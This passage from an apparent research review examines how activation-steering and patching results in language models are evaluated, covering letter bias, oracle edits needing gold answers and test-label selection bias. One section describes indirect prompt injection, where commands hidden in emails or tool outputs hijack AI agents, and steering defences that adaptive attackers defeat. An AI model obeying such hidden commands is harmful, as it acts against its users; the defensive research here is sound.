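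The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the original gain came from letters. Suppose each vector has a letter part a and a meaning part b, and their effects add. Averaged over the two cyclic assignments, the letter-following effect should be a − b/2 and the meaning-following effect b − a/2. Setting these equal to the observed averages gives a ≈ 3.6 and b ≈ 1.2. In the three swaps the cross terms cancel, so the averages estimate a and b directly, at 3.6 and 0.9. The two estimates of a + b are 4.8 and 4.5, close to the measured 4.63. Under this simple model, letters produced 75% to 80% of the original gain.

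Gao and colleagues repeated the test with the attention-head method from *Inference-Time Intervention*. Under the five new assignments, letter-following effects ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 and meaning-following effects from −3.05 to 1.71. These are averages over three models. They exclude Llama because the method produced no gain in it even in the original format.

### Letter, row or misunderstanding

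In the first test, each letter stayed in its own row, so a push towards C could also have been a push towards the third row. The researchers therefore combined all six assignments with all six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for a total of 108 conditions. In every model, the effect followed the symbol more than the row.

The effect was much weaker with new symbols, however. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. The vector seems to promote mainly the letter C and, to a lesser extent, whatever symbol comes third in the series.

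More worryingly, the models may not have understood the reassigned prompts. Without steering, their average accuracy was only 47% to 51%, where guessing gives 33%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 309 pairs that an unsteered model got right under all six assignments. On these pairs, the letter-following effect still exceeded the meaning-following effect by 0.43, compared with 0.58 on all pairs. Poor comprehension may therefore explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

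### The part of the vector that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. For a given prompt, the gradient g of the logit difference between C and A is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises C over A fastest. Adding αv to the activation changes that difference by approximately

Δ(logit C − logit A) ≈ α(g · v)

They computed such gradients for every pair of letters on training prompts and found the few directions that account for most of them. Between 4 and 16 directions, out of several thousand, covered over 90% of the squared gradient length on validation prompts. These directions form what the researchers call an output-sensitive subspace. They split each vector into a part inside the subspace and a perpendicular remainder, whose squared lengths add up to that of the whole vector:

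‖v‖² = ‖v_inside‖² + ‖v_outside‖²

On average, the inside part had 15.4% of the squared length, or about 39% of the length. By itself it kept 96.3% of the letter-following effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%.

These percentages are less surprising given that the gradients lie almost entirely inside the subspace, since the formula then implies that the outside part can hardly move the letter logits. A comparison with random vectors is more informative. Random vectors inside the same subspace, with the same length as the inside part, had a letter-following effect of 0.009, measured as a difference in probability. The inside part had an effect of 0.207, so its effect depends on its specific direction within the subspace.

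Projecting out the output directions to clean the vector removed the letter effect here but left little else. The meaning-following effect was only 0.018 for the whole vector and 0.006 for the remainder after projection. Scaling the remainder up to the whole vector's length raised its effect to just 0.007.

Gao and colleagues also built a vector from the average gradient alone, whose only information about social norms is which letters to promote and demote. At the same length as the original vector, it had almost twice the letter-following effect (0.417 compared with 0.215). A researcher who saw only a large gain in the original format could not tell which kind of vector had produced it.

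Where the researchers took the vector mattered a great deal. Taking it at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared, reduced the letter-following effect by 98.3%. The meaning-following effect also fell, so this was not a way to obtain a useful vector. Moving to an earlier layer was more promising:

| Depth in the model | Gain in original format | Letter-following, new assignments | Meaning-following, new assignments |
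|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

All the vectors in this comparison have the same length as the one at 75% depth. The vector at 50% depth gives more than three quarters of the best gain and follows meaning more than letters. But a researcher who chose among these depths by score in the original format would pick 75%, where letter-following is strongest.

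### Cases where the vector follows meaning

The pattern did not hold on Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good. There, the average meaning-following effect was positive and larger than the letter-following effect under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the result depends on the task and set-up. The choice of layer could also explain the difference between datasets, because in three of the four models they used an earlier layer than on NormBank, and halfway through the model the NormBank vectors also favoured meaning. Running both datasets at the same layers would help to separate the two explanations.

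Qwen is a clearer exception. On MNLI, the sentence-pair collection from the previous section, meaning-following was stronger than letter-following in Qwen under all five new assignments, while the reverse was true in Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The evidence that a model with a firmer grasp of the task gives a better vector is mixed. Qwen was the most accurate model on some assignments, at up to 83%, but Gemma answered at least 64% of items correctly under every assignment and still had the strongest preference for letters.

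Qwen's result on NormBank differs between two analyses. Across the 108 conditions, its meaning-following effect exceeded its letter-following effect by 0.65. In the layer comparison, which used only A/B/C and measured probabilities, letter-following was stronger at 75% depth. The analyses differ in several ways, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

### Multiple-choice scores and open-ended answers

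A vector that follows an answer's meaning, whichever letter the answer is given, may still fail when the model writes freely. Panickssery and colleagues reported that their vectors changed all seven tested behaviours in open-ended answers, as rated by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues retested three of these vectors on two Llama 2 models. The hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their original effect when A and B were swapped, so neither was simply promoting a letter.

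The refusal vector nevertheless did not increase refusals in open-ended answers. Three language-model judges rated the answers from 0 to 10, and the average change was −0.13 (interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it made open-ended answers more sycophantic by 1.11 points. The hallucination vector raised both scores, although the increase in open-ended answers was clear only in the larger model. The judges agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 180 answers, so poor grading is unlikely to explain these differences.

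Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives independent evidence from four models. Raj chose the layer and strength on validation questions, froze them, and measured the effect on held-out questions in the same two-option format. The average gain was almost unchanged, at 0.125 on validation and 0.124 on the held-out questions. Raj then used the frozen vectors on open-ended prompts, with another judge and a scale from 0 to 4:

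| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. There were just 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj did not check the judge against human judgements. Still, adding the refusal vector failed to increase refusals in free text in both studies, and the near-perfect agreement on held-out multiple-choice questions did not predict this.

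### Varying the format when building and testing

Varying the letter assignment while building the vector can reduce letter-following. Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six assignments, averaged the six, and rescaled the result to the original length. In the vector from taboo to expected, for instance, each letter stands for the target twice and for the source twice, so any constant push towards a letter cancels in the average.

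Averaged across the 108 conditions, letter-following minus meaning-following fell from 0.58 to −0.96. Llama and Gemma switched from following letters to following meaning, Qwen followed meaning more strongly than before, and Mistral still followed letters slightly more than meaning. The gain in the original format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, roughly as expected if most of it had come from letters. When the model had to answer with the label words instead of letters, the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

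A researcher who judged the two vectors only in the original format would have kept the worse one. Researchers should therefore vary the answer format when building an edit, when testing it, or preferably both. With two options, swapping the letters is enough to show whether an effect follows them, because an effect tied only to the letters will reverse. With three options, cyclically reassigning the letters is a harder test than swapping two of them, because a swap leaves one label in its old place.

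The best test uses a format that was not used to build the vector, for the same reason that researchers hold out items. The 108 conditions tested the averaged vector with new symbols but reused the six assignments it was built from, so its gain with label words is more convincing evidence. Tests of a claim about what a model writes in ordinary use have to include open-ended answers.

A vector can also absorb incidental differences other than letters, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words and task framing. Balancing letters would not remove the dependence on the model's initial preference that *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* describes, because the researchers found that dependence when they scored the answers themselves instead of their letters.

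A vector that follows meaning may still be a label override, pushing every item towards "expected" regardless of the context. To check this, Gao and colleagues used the matched contexts to test whether steering made the model better at ranking the chef above the engineer on the scale from taboo to expected. Compared with random vectors, the original vector lowered ranking accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points across the four answer formats, and the averaged vector by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Some of these losses are too small to distinguish from zero, but neither vector improved average ranking accuracy in any format.

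## Edits that need the correct answer at run time

The steering vectors discussed so far stay the same for every input. Activation patching instead makes a separate edit for each input, so it can require the correct answer to every new question.

### Activation patching step by step

Patching uses a donor input, which supplies an activation, and a recipient input, which receives it:

1. Run the model on the donor and store its activation at a chosen layer and token position.
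2. Run the model on the recipient up to the same layer and position.
3. Overwrite the recipient's activation with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answer with the recipient's original answer.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used prompts that ask a model to name the tool it needs. In one pair, the donor prompt asked for the weather in Reykjavik and the recipient prompt asked for the sum of 24 and 76. They copied the activation at the last token, just before the model names a tool, from the donor to the recipient. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, patching changed none of 100 choices at layer 16 and all of them at layer 18.

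Each of those changes made a right answer wrong, because the model now named the weather tool for an arithmetic question. Patching passes on the donor's answer, so it corrects a mistake only if that answer is also correct for the recipient. A researcher who picks donors to ensure this is using the recipient's correct answer to choose the edit.

The researcher also needs the answer key to patch only items that the model got wrong, as with the trigger in the earlier yes/no example. Accuracy on those items starts at 0%, so the edit can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

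Patching at the last layer replaces the only activation that the logits depend on, so the recipient always gives the donor's answer. Accuracy after patching is therefore the share of pairs in which the donor's answer matches the recipient's gold label.

### Forty-two wrong answers about cause and effect

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, patched at exactly this point. They used yes/no questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained on ordinary causal questions read the right answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations 99.4% of the time, while the model answered 50.0% correctly. To test whether a different internal state could produce the right answer, they patched activations from 41 commonsense questions the model got right into 42 questions it got wrong.

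| New state at the last token | Items corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The item's own state (a check on the procedure) | 0 of 42 | 0% |
| Its own state plus the average donor-minus-recipient difference | 8 of 42 | 19.0% |
| The state of a random other item | 13 of 42 | 31.0% |
| The full state of the matched donor | 24 of 42 | 57.1% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that a donor's state is enough to correct more than half of the errors. They matched donors to recipients by the type of causal structure in the question, and the types agreed in 40 of the 42 pairs. They don't report matching them by correct answer.

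Because the patch replaces the last token's state after the final block, the model must output the donor's answer. The model had answered every donor correctly, so a patch corrects an item exactly when the donor and the recipient have the same gold label. The number of corrected items therefore measures only how often the labels matched, which was in 24 of the 42 pairs. Donors with matching labels would have corrected all 42 items, and donors with opposite labels would have corrected none.

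The 57.1% therefore measures how often the labels match, and it doesn't show that the donor's state contains anything useful about the recipient's question. Its 95% interval, from 42.9% to 71.4%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

The comparison with random states doesn't change this. Ding and Zhang attribute the 31.0% to a mild tendency to answer "Yes" when the representation is scrambled. But a state taken from another item isn't scrambled, and it produces that item's answer. The 26-point gap may only reflect how common "Yes" and "No" were among the two sets of donors.

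The average difference is a steering vector, but Ding and Zhang computed it from the same 42 pairs they tested it on. At the last layer, it pushes every item towards the same answer, so all eight corrected items must have the same gold label. Ding and Zhang did not apply any of these edits to items that the model already got right, so the harm rate is unknown.

### Fixed edits that use no donor

Ding and Zhang also tested an edit that needs no donor. They found a direction using only commonsense questions and set each activation's component along it to the commonsense average. On all 80 questions that contradict common sense, accuracy went from 50.0% to 51.2%, or to 48.7% with a stronger push. With so few questions, they treat changes of less than about ten points as unresolved, so a modest effect remains possible.

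Yu and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they tried both kinds of edit on attacks against AI agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material the agent reads, such as an email or a tool's output. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, records whether the agent ignores the command and completes the user's task or obeys the command, which is the equivalent of a wrong answer here.

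For the oracle version, the researchers paired runs that shared a task but ended differently, and swapped their states at layer 20. Putting states from runs that resisted the attack into hijacked runs lowered the attack success rate to 15.2%. The reverse swap raised it to 65.4% in resisting runs, while three control patches produced only 5.6% to 7.5%.

The swap can't serve as a defence because it requires knowing that the current run will be hijacked and having a second run of the same task in which the hijacking fails. Anyone with that second run could use its actions instead.

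The version without a donor uses a difference of means from training runs, hijacked minus resisting, scaled to length 1. With d as this direction and μ as the average of h · d on harmless prompts, the edit is

h' = h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) · d

The edit changes an activation only if its component along d exceeds the harmless average, which can be checked without a label. The researchers fixed the direction, layer and strength before the evaluation. At their strength of λ = 32, an activation that starts 1 unit above the average ends 31 units below it, so the edit does much more than restore a normal value.

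They tested it on 240 attacks in each of two simulated environments:

| Edit | Attack success, Slack | Attack success, Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| Random direction | 34.2% | not reported |
| Trained direction | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| Trained direction, tested on attack types left out of training | 24.6% | 22.5% |

The trained direction reduced successful attacks by about 40%, and success on harmless tasks changed by less than two percentage points. The swap prevented about 85% of attacks in the runs it was applied to. The two tests used different runs, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of what the donor contributes.

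The fixed edit can be deployed only in a narrow setting. A direction trained on controlled tool outputs had almost no effect in Slack. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed direction failed against attackers who adapted to it. Attack success was 26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after.

### Using correct solutions only for calibration

A method can also use donors in advance and not need them at run time. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) presents such a method for mathematics problems and tests it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

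They ran the model on 1,000 training problems. For each problem it got wrong, they found the first step at which its layer-16 activation sharply reversed direction. They then fed the model the gold solution, took the activation at the same step, and subtracted the activation from the failed attempt. Clustering these differences gave 142 correction vectors.

At run time, a monitor compares the layer-16 activations h_t and h_(t−1) at successive tokens:

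c_t = (h_t · h_(t−1)) / (‖h_t‖ ‖h_(t−1)‖)

The method also converts h_t into a probability distribution over next tokens and computes its entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread out. If c_t is below −0.6 and the entropy is above 2.5, the method discards the latest token, adds a correction vector at strength 0.1 and generates the token again. It chooses the vector with the largest dot product with the current activation. This procedure doesn't require the answer to the current problem.

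On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised accuracy from 28.8% to 44.0%. It solved 80 problems that the unedited model got wrong (a repair rate of 22.5%) and failed four that the unedited model got right (a harm rate of 2.8%).

It is less clear that the correction vectors are responsible. If h* is the activation on a correct path, the best vector δ maximises δ · (h* − h), but h* is unknown at run time. Gupta and Kumar replace h* − h with h, arguing that h* and h are close. But then their difference would be near zero, not near h. The selection rule may still work, but this argument doesn't justify it. Their ablations also don't try random vectors in place of the correction vectors, a test that would show whether the information from gold solutions matters.

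The monitor is also weak. On 200 problems, it flagged 40 of the 150 wrong answers (26.7%) and 11 of the 50 right ones (22.0%).

The calibration problems come from the training split of MATH, separate from the test problems. It is unclear where the 100 problems used to choose the settings come from. The main text places them in the training set, but an appendix describes them as MATH-500 problems outside the 500-problem test set, which is impossible because MATH-500 has only 500 problems. The tables for these 100 problems also list accuracies such as 38.1% and 44.3%, although a single run on 100 problems can give only whole percentages. Gupta and Kumar also compared layers 14 and 16 on all 500 test problems and got accuracies of 29.2% and 44.0%. If this comparison influenced their choice of layer, that choice depended partly on the test labels.

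### The correct answer in a repair prompt

The same dependence can arise when the edit changes text instead of activations. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) repairs the step-by-step records of failed agent runs. A language model proposes three corrected versions of each step, and the method works out how the run would have continued from each. A proposal counts as a repair if the final answer becomes correct.

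The prompt that asks for corrections includes the gold answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. To measure its influence, the researchers removed it and compared the share of proposals that succeeded:

| Benchmark | With gold answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web search) | 62.6% | 41.4% |
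| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | 64.7% | 58.7% |

The gold answer helped on the two search tasks but not on MBPP or GSM8K. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to how they check repairs. Running a program against tests limits what can count as a repair, whereas on search tasks a language model judges the result. MBPP fits this explanation. It is unclear whether GSM8K does, because they describe its check as running code in one place and as a language model's prediction in another. The largest effect, on SealQA Hard, comes from only 21 failed runs.

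The type of answer may matter too. A search question's answer is often a name or fact, which a model can put straight into a query or a reasoning step, whereas the final number of a mathematics problem doesn't show which step went wrong.

Removing the answer from the prompt does not make the method deployable. The key still determines which runs failed and which proposals count as repairs, and selection alone can produce a high repair rate. If each proposal succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

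1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each proposal has a 5% chance of success, a run with eight steps and three proposals per step has a 71% chance of finding a "repair". A deployed coding agent could select proposals this way if it had tests for the program, but a deployed search agent has no correct answer to check them against.

### What an oracle edit can show

Oracle edits are still useful for finding where information affects the output. When Yu and colleagues patched layer after layer, the output switched to the donor's choice of tool between layers 16 and 18. A patch near the end of the network will always transfer the donor's answer, so the informative result is how early the transfer begins. Patching can show this even if the donor's answer is wrong.

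Patching can also help show which part of an activation matters. Yu and colleagues copied only the donor's component along a single direction, which changed between 82% and 98% of tool choices at layers 18 to 22. Copying everything except that component changed between 4% and 7%. The direction came from prompts that contrast instructions with data, although both tool prompts were instructions. The result shows that the choice of tool is sensitive to this direction, but not that the model normally uses it to choose.

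An oracle can also measure how much room there is for improvement, provided that it selects the best option for each item. Let S be a set of possible edits that includes making no edit, and let a_i(e) be 1 if item i is answered correctly after edit e and 0 otherwise. For any rule π that chooses an edit from S by looking at the input x_i,

average of a_i(π(x_i)) ≤ average of max over e in S of a_i(e)

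The right-hand side is an upper bound for that set of edits. In Gupta and Kumar's experiment, the unedited model solved 144 of 500 problems and the method solved 80 others. A perfect rule for switching the method on or off would therefore solve 224, or 44.8%. The method alone reached 44.0%, so a better switch could add at most 0.8 percentage points.

The bound is useless if the edits in S can force every possible answer. On yes/no questions, a set that contains "force yes" and "force no" always has an upper bound of 100%, even if the model has no ability to answer them.

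### When inserting the correct value does harm

Many oracle edits insert a value known to be correct instead of searching for the best option. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deployable edit can do better than such an edit, contrary to the assumption behind using them.

A concept-based model first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak, and then uses them to predict the final label. Some versions also have a residual, a set of extra numbers for information that the attributes leave out. A user can replace a mistaken attribute with its true value, but this does not change the residual.

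In the counterexample, the correct output is C + bU, where C is a known attribute and U is a hidden one. Both are 0 or 1, and b is greater than 1. The model predicts C, sometimes wrongly, and its residual encodes only whether U differs from that prediction. The final step recovers U by combining the prediction with the residual.

Take b = 3, C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct output is 1:

| | Value used for C | Residual | Recovered U | Output | Error |
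|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 (wrong) | no difference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 (right) | no difference | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The original mistake did limited damage because the residual matched it. Correcting the attribute breaks that match, so the model now gets U wrong. If the model mispredicts C with probability p, correcting it raises the mean squared error from p to b²p, which grows without bound as b increases. An oracle trigger that limits the correction to mistaken attributes would not help, because the correction already changes only those cases.

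Activation patching carries a similar risk. It replaces the activation at one position, while those at other positions still come from the original input. A failed oracle edit therefore doesn't prove that every edit at that place would fail.

Verghese and colleagues found the same kind of harm in models that identify 200 bird species from photographs. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198. When the models were trained to predict well after a full correction, the same correction lowered the loss by 0.0019. Even then, when attributes were corrected one at a time, the loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the sampled orders. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced that share to 51.4% and made the remaining increases much smaller.

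## Choosing layer, strength and position without the evaluation labels

A fixed steering vector doesn't need the correct answer at run time, but someone has to choose where to add it and how strongly. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best. If they score the combinations on the evaluation items, the edit depends on those items' gold labels, even if the vector came from other data.

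The grid search in *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) covers 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32, well over 100 combinations, but the researchers scored them on a validation split, not on the test items. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual tuning of strength as ad hoc.

### The best of many useless settings

Suppose a setting changes whether the model is right on 20% of items, half of them in each direction. On average, it does nothing. For a single item, the change in correctness is +1 with probability 0.1, −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.2. Over n items, the change in accuracy has a standard error of

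SE = √(0.2 / n)

With 200 items, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 100 useless settings will show a gain of about 7.9 points. A model that scored 60% would seem to reach 68%, but would still score about 60% on new questions with the same setting.

| Independent useless settings tried | Average gain of the best, 200 items | Average gain of the best, 1,273 items |
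|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 5.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10.2 points | 4.1 points |

When settings are chosen using the evaluation labels, more test items help a good deal, and a larger search does less harm than its size suggests. Choosing one of 100 settings can reveal at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) of information about the answer key, which contains 200 bits for a test of 200 balanced yes/no questions.

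The table also shows that comparing methods with different numbers of settings can be unfair. On 200 items, a useless method with 100 settings has an advantage of about 4 points over a useless method with five. The unedited model has no settings to search, so it gets no such advantage.

The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for selecting among candidates. In simulations of clinical risk scores, *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) tested an interval that ignored the selection step. It worked well with one candidate score, but with 100 candidates it contained the true value only 70% of the time.

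Results from real settings are correlated, which lowers all of these figures. Adding a vector at layer 15 will mostly change the same answers as adding it at layer 16, so the two settings will have similar chance errors. If the errors of every pair of settings have correlation ρ, the expected gain of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because error shared by all the settings doesn't affect which one scores highest. With ρ = 0.75, the 7.9 points become about 4. The inflation is also small when one setting is much better than the others, since it will usually score highest whichever items the researcher uses.

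### How large the gap is in practice

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of which activations make the best steering vector for behaviours such as refusing or writing in an emoji-heavy style. In place of gold labels, it used another language model to judge whether each output showed the behaviour and was still readable. With the same prompts, the average success rate was 47.6% using the activation at the last token and 33.3% using the average over all tokens.

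Those figures are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths on the evaluation questions. Ye and colleagues repeated one comparison with settings chosen on validation questions instead. The last prompt token still did better than an average across the answer's tokens, but its advantage shrank by 8% to 9%, from 0.217 to 0.198 in Llama and from 0.313 to 0.287 in Qwen. Both sides of the original comparison were tuned by the same search, so much of the inflation should cancel out in the difference. The separate success rates may be inflated by more.

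For probes on language models, the gaps are also small:

- Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, compared probes chosen by test score with probes chosen on validation data. Across 24 tasks, the difference was between 0 and 1.4 points.
- In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, the best layer's accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than that of a layer chosen on held-out data.
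- *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an optimistic bias of at most 0.010.

Correlation between layers probably explains much of this. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015 on the measure of probe quality, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Even so, nine of 12 models scored lower on a separate test split than on validation.

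*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports almost no bias for correctness probes, but it compares a procedure that searches for the best number of dimensions with one that always uses eight. The second procedure doesn't search over dimensions, so the comparison can't show how much doing so on the test items would have inflated the score.

Much larger gaps are possible. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain recordings and calculated a selection penalty for each combination of model and dataset:

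penalty = (highest test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer that did best on validation)

The average penalty for choosing the layer on validation data was 0.034, and the maximum was 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, this choice reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer beats the last one. Some of the penalty may come from differences between people. In one dataset, the validation recordings come from two people and the test recordings from two others, so a layer that suits the first pair may not suit the second. The penalty therefore combines luck on the test set with the loss from choosing a worse layer.

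The penalty can't be negative by definition, so a positive average is not surprising in itself. For the same reason, when an oracle edit beats a fixed choice of layers, *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats only the size of the lead as informative.

For steering, then, the arithmetic above is closer to a worst case than a typical one. An inflation of one or two points still matters if the claimed improvement is only three points.

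### Separate sets and frozen settings

Keeping the test labels out of the settings takes five steps:

1. Divide the labelled items into a fitting set, a selection set and a test set, and keep all variants of a question in the same set.
2. Build a vector on the fitting set for each candidate layer and position.
3. Score every combination of layer, position and strength on the selection set, and choose one by a rule written down beforehand.
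4. Freeze the settings, the prompt format and the grading code.
5. Run the frozen edit on the test set and report the result.

If the researcher returns to step 3 because the test result was disappointing, the test set has become a second selection set, and an unbiased measurement requires new items.

Keeping variants of a question together matters because a setting that fixes one wording by chance will probably fix a paraphrase too. A paraphrase in the test set would then preserve the inflation that the split should remove. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps contrasting pairs together when choosing a layer to probe, and *Character Information in Language Models* does the same with all prompts about one word. Variants also reduce the effective size of a test set. If 200 items are really 50 questions in four wordings that always flip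 together, the standard error is 6.3 points instead of 3.2.

The selection set also has to resemble the intended use. Otherwise, even if it is kept separate from the evaluation data, it can lead to the wrong setting, as the original answer format did in Gao and colleagues' comparison of layers.

When there are too few labels for separate training, validation and test sets, nested cross-validation uses every item for each purpose at different times. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it to choose among eight values for a probe's penalty on large weights. The researchers divide the questions into five folds and set one aside. For each penalty value, they train a probe on three of the remaining folds and score it on the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been used for scoring. They pick the value with the best average score,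 retrain on all four folds, and only then score the probe on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each of the five folds.

The same scheme would work for a steering vector, but it takes a lot of compute. With five folds and 100 settings, each item needs 400 steered runs for selection and one for the final score. A single selection set needs only 100 runs per selection item and one per test item.

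*BRIDGE* (2026) notes that nested cross-validation estimates how well the selection procedure works, not how well one particular model does, because each fold may lead to different settings. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, which used 50 splits of 444 programming tasks, layer 30 was selected in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The disagreement did little harm there, since the layers next to the best one performed about equally well. A researcher who wants to deploy one edit still has to run the selection again on all the development data and freeze the resulting settings.

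A plot of test scores for every layer is still worth publishing, as long as readers don't mistake its peak for the performance of a layer chosen without the test labels. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) calls its best-layer result a descriptive maximum and recommends choosing the layer on a small calibration set before deploying the probe.

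### How small the selection set can be

Many researchers choose steering settings on very few examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) recommends 50 to 100 when computing resources are limited. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses 30 synthetic examples that appear in neither of its test benchmarks. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses 10 extra examples to look for the smallest effective strength that keeps the text natural. It finds that the settings also work on other datasets.

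If we choose the best of 100 independent useless settings using 50 items, its score on those items would be inflated by about 16 points. This does not inflate the test score if the test items are separate from the selection items. With a small selection set, though, we may choose a mediocre setting, which makes the edit look worse than it could be.

Skipping selection can be worse. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a study of steering against biased answers, found that no configuration was best everywhere and that some default settings did harm. Choosing the configuration on held-out question templates reversed the harm from every such default, and overall gave five wins, one tie and one small loss.

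### Inference-Time Intervention and AxBench

*Inference-Time Intervention* was an early attempt to make a model more truthful by editing activations, and the researchers separated most of their choices from the test labels. They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and edited the outputs of selected attention heads:

h' = h + ασθ

θ is the direction for one head, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it. The strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations.

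They split the questions into two halves, developed the edit on one, tested it on the other, and then swapped them. Within the development half, they trained a probe on each head and ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation examples. They computed the directions from the whole development half. Neither the ranking nor the directions used the test half's labels.

The researchers instead set the number of heads and the strength once, at 48 heads and α = 15, using 81 TruthfulQA questions, and used these values in both folds. If the 81 questions also remained in the test halves, about a tenth of the test labels had influenced the settings. The effect would be small, because under the assumptions used above, the best of 100 useless settings would gain 12.5 points on 81 questions, which adds only 1.2 points to an average over all 817.

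The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Picking the best-scoring setting can't explain a gain that large. Even if the researchers had tried 100 useless settings on all 817 questions, and each had switched half of the answers between right and wrong, the best would have gained only about 6 points.

The researchers also tested the edit on three datasets besides TruthfulQA, without fitting new directions. Accuracy rose by roughly 5 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These gains are better evidence of transfer because the datasets' labels had no influence on the directions. They are much smaller than Alpaca's gain on TruthfulQA, but the tasks and scoring also differ, so the difference doesn't measure how closely the edit was fitted to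 TruthfulQA.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a different scheme to compare steering methods on 500 concepts. They fix the layers in advance. For each concept and method, they try 14 strengths on 10 instructions, and a language model rates the outputs. They choose the strength with the best ratings on five of the instructions and report its ratings on the other five.

This removes the direct advantage of trying 14 strengths. However, a choice based on five instructions is noisy, and averaging over 500 concepts doesn't undo the losses from choosing badly. The scheme probably favours methods that work across a wide range of strengths, since a poor choice lowers their scores less. It also relies on tuning each concept separately, which would take 70 rated outputs for a new concept, whereas *Inference-Time Intervention* applies one strength to every question.

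Wu and colleagues also tuned some training settings on 10 concepts that overlap with the 500 they tested. This leak involves at most 2% of the test concepts and is unlikely to change the ranking of methods.

### Directions built without labels

Some methods find directions without gold labels, but a researcher who then picks among those directions by test score is using the test's gold labels to choose. If the researcher tried a hundred random vectors on a 200-item test and kept the best one, it would show a gain of up to 7.9 points, even though random vectors contain no information about the answer key.

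One comparison method in *Inference-Time Intervention*, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. It needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used labels to choose the sign. They also searched over strengths. Choosing a sign takes only one bit of information from the labels, but if a useless vector and its reverse have opposite effects, keeping the better of the two on 200 test items gives an average gain of 2.5 points.

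Sparse autoencoders also require a choice, because they learn thousands of features from unlabelled text and somebody has to decide which one to use for a given concept. In *AxBench*, these features steered worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the features come close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, when a supervised procedure selects and names them. The resulting edit is supervised even if the labels come from other data, so a fair comparison would give the other methods the same labels.

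### Choosing a layer from the training activations

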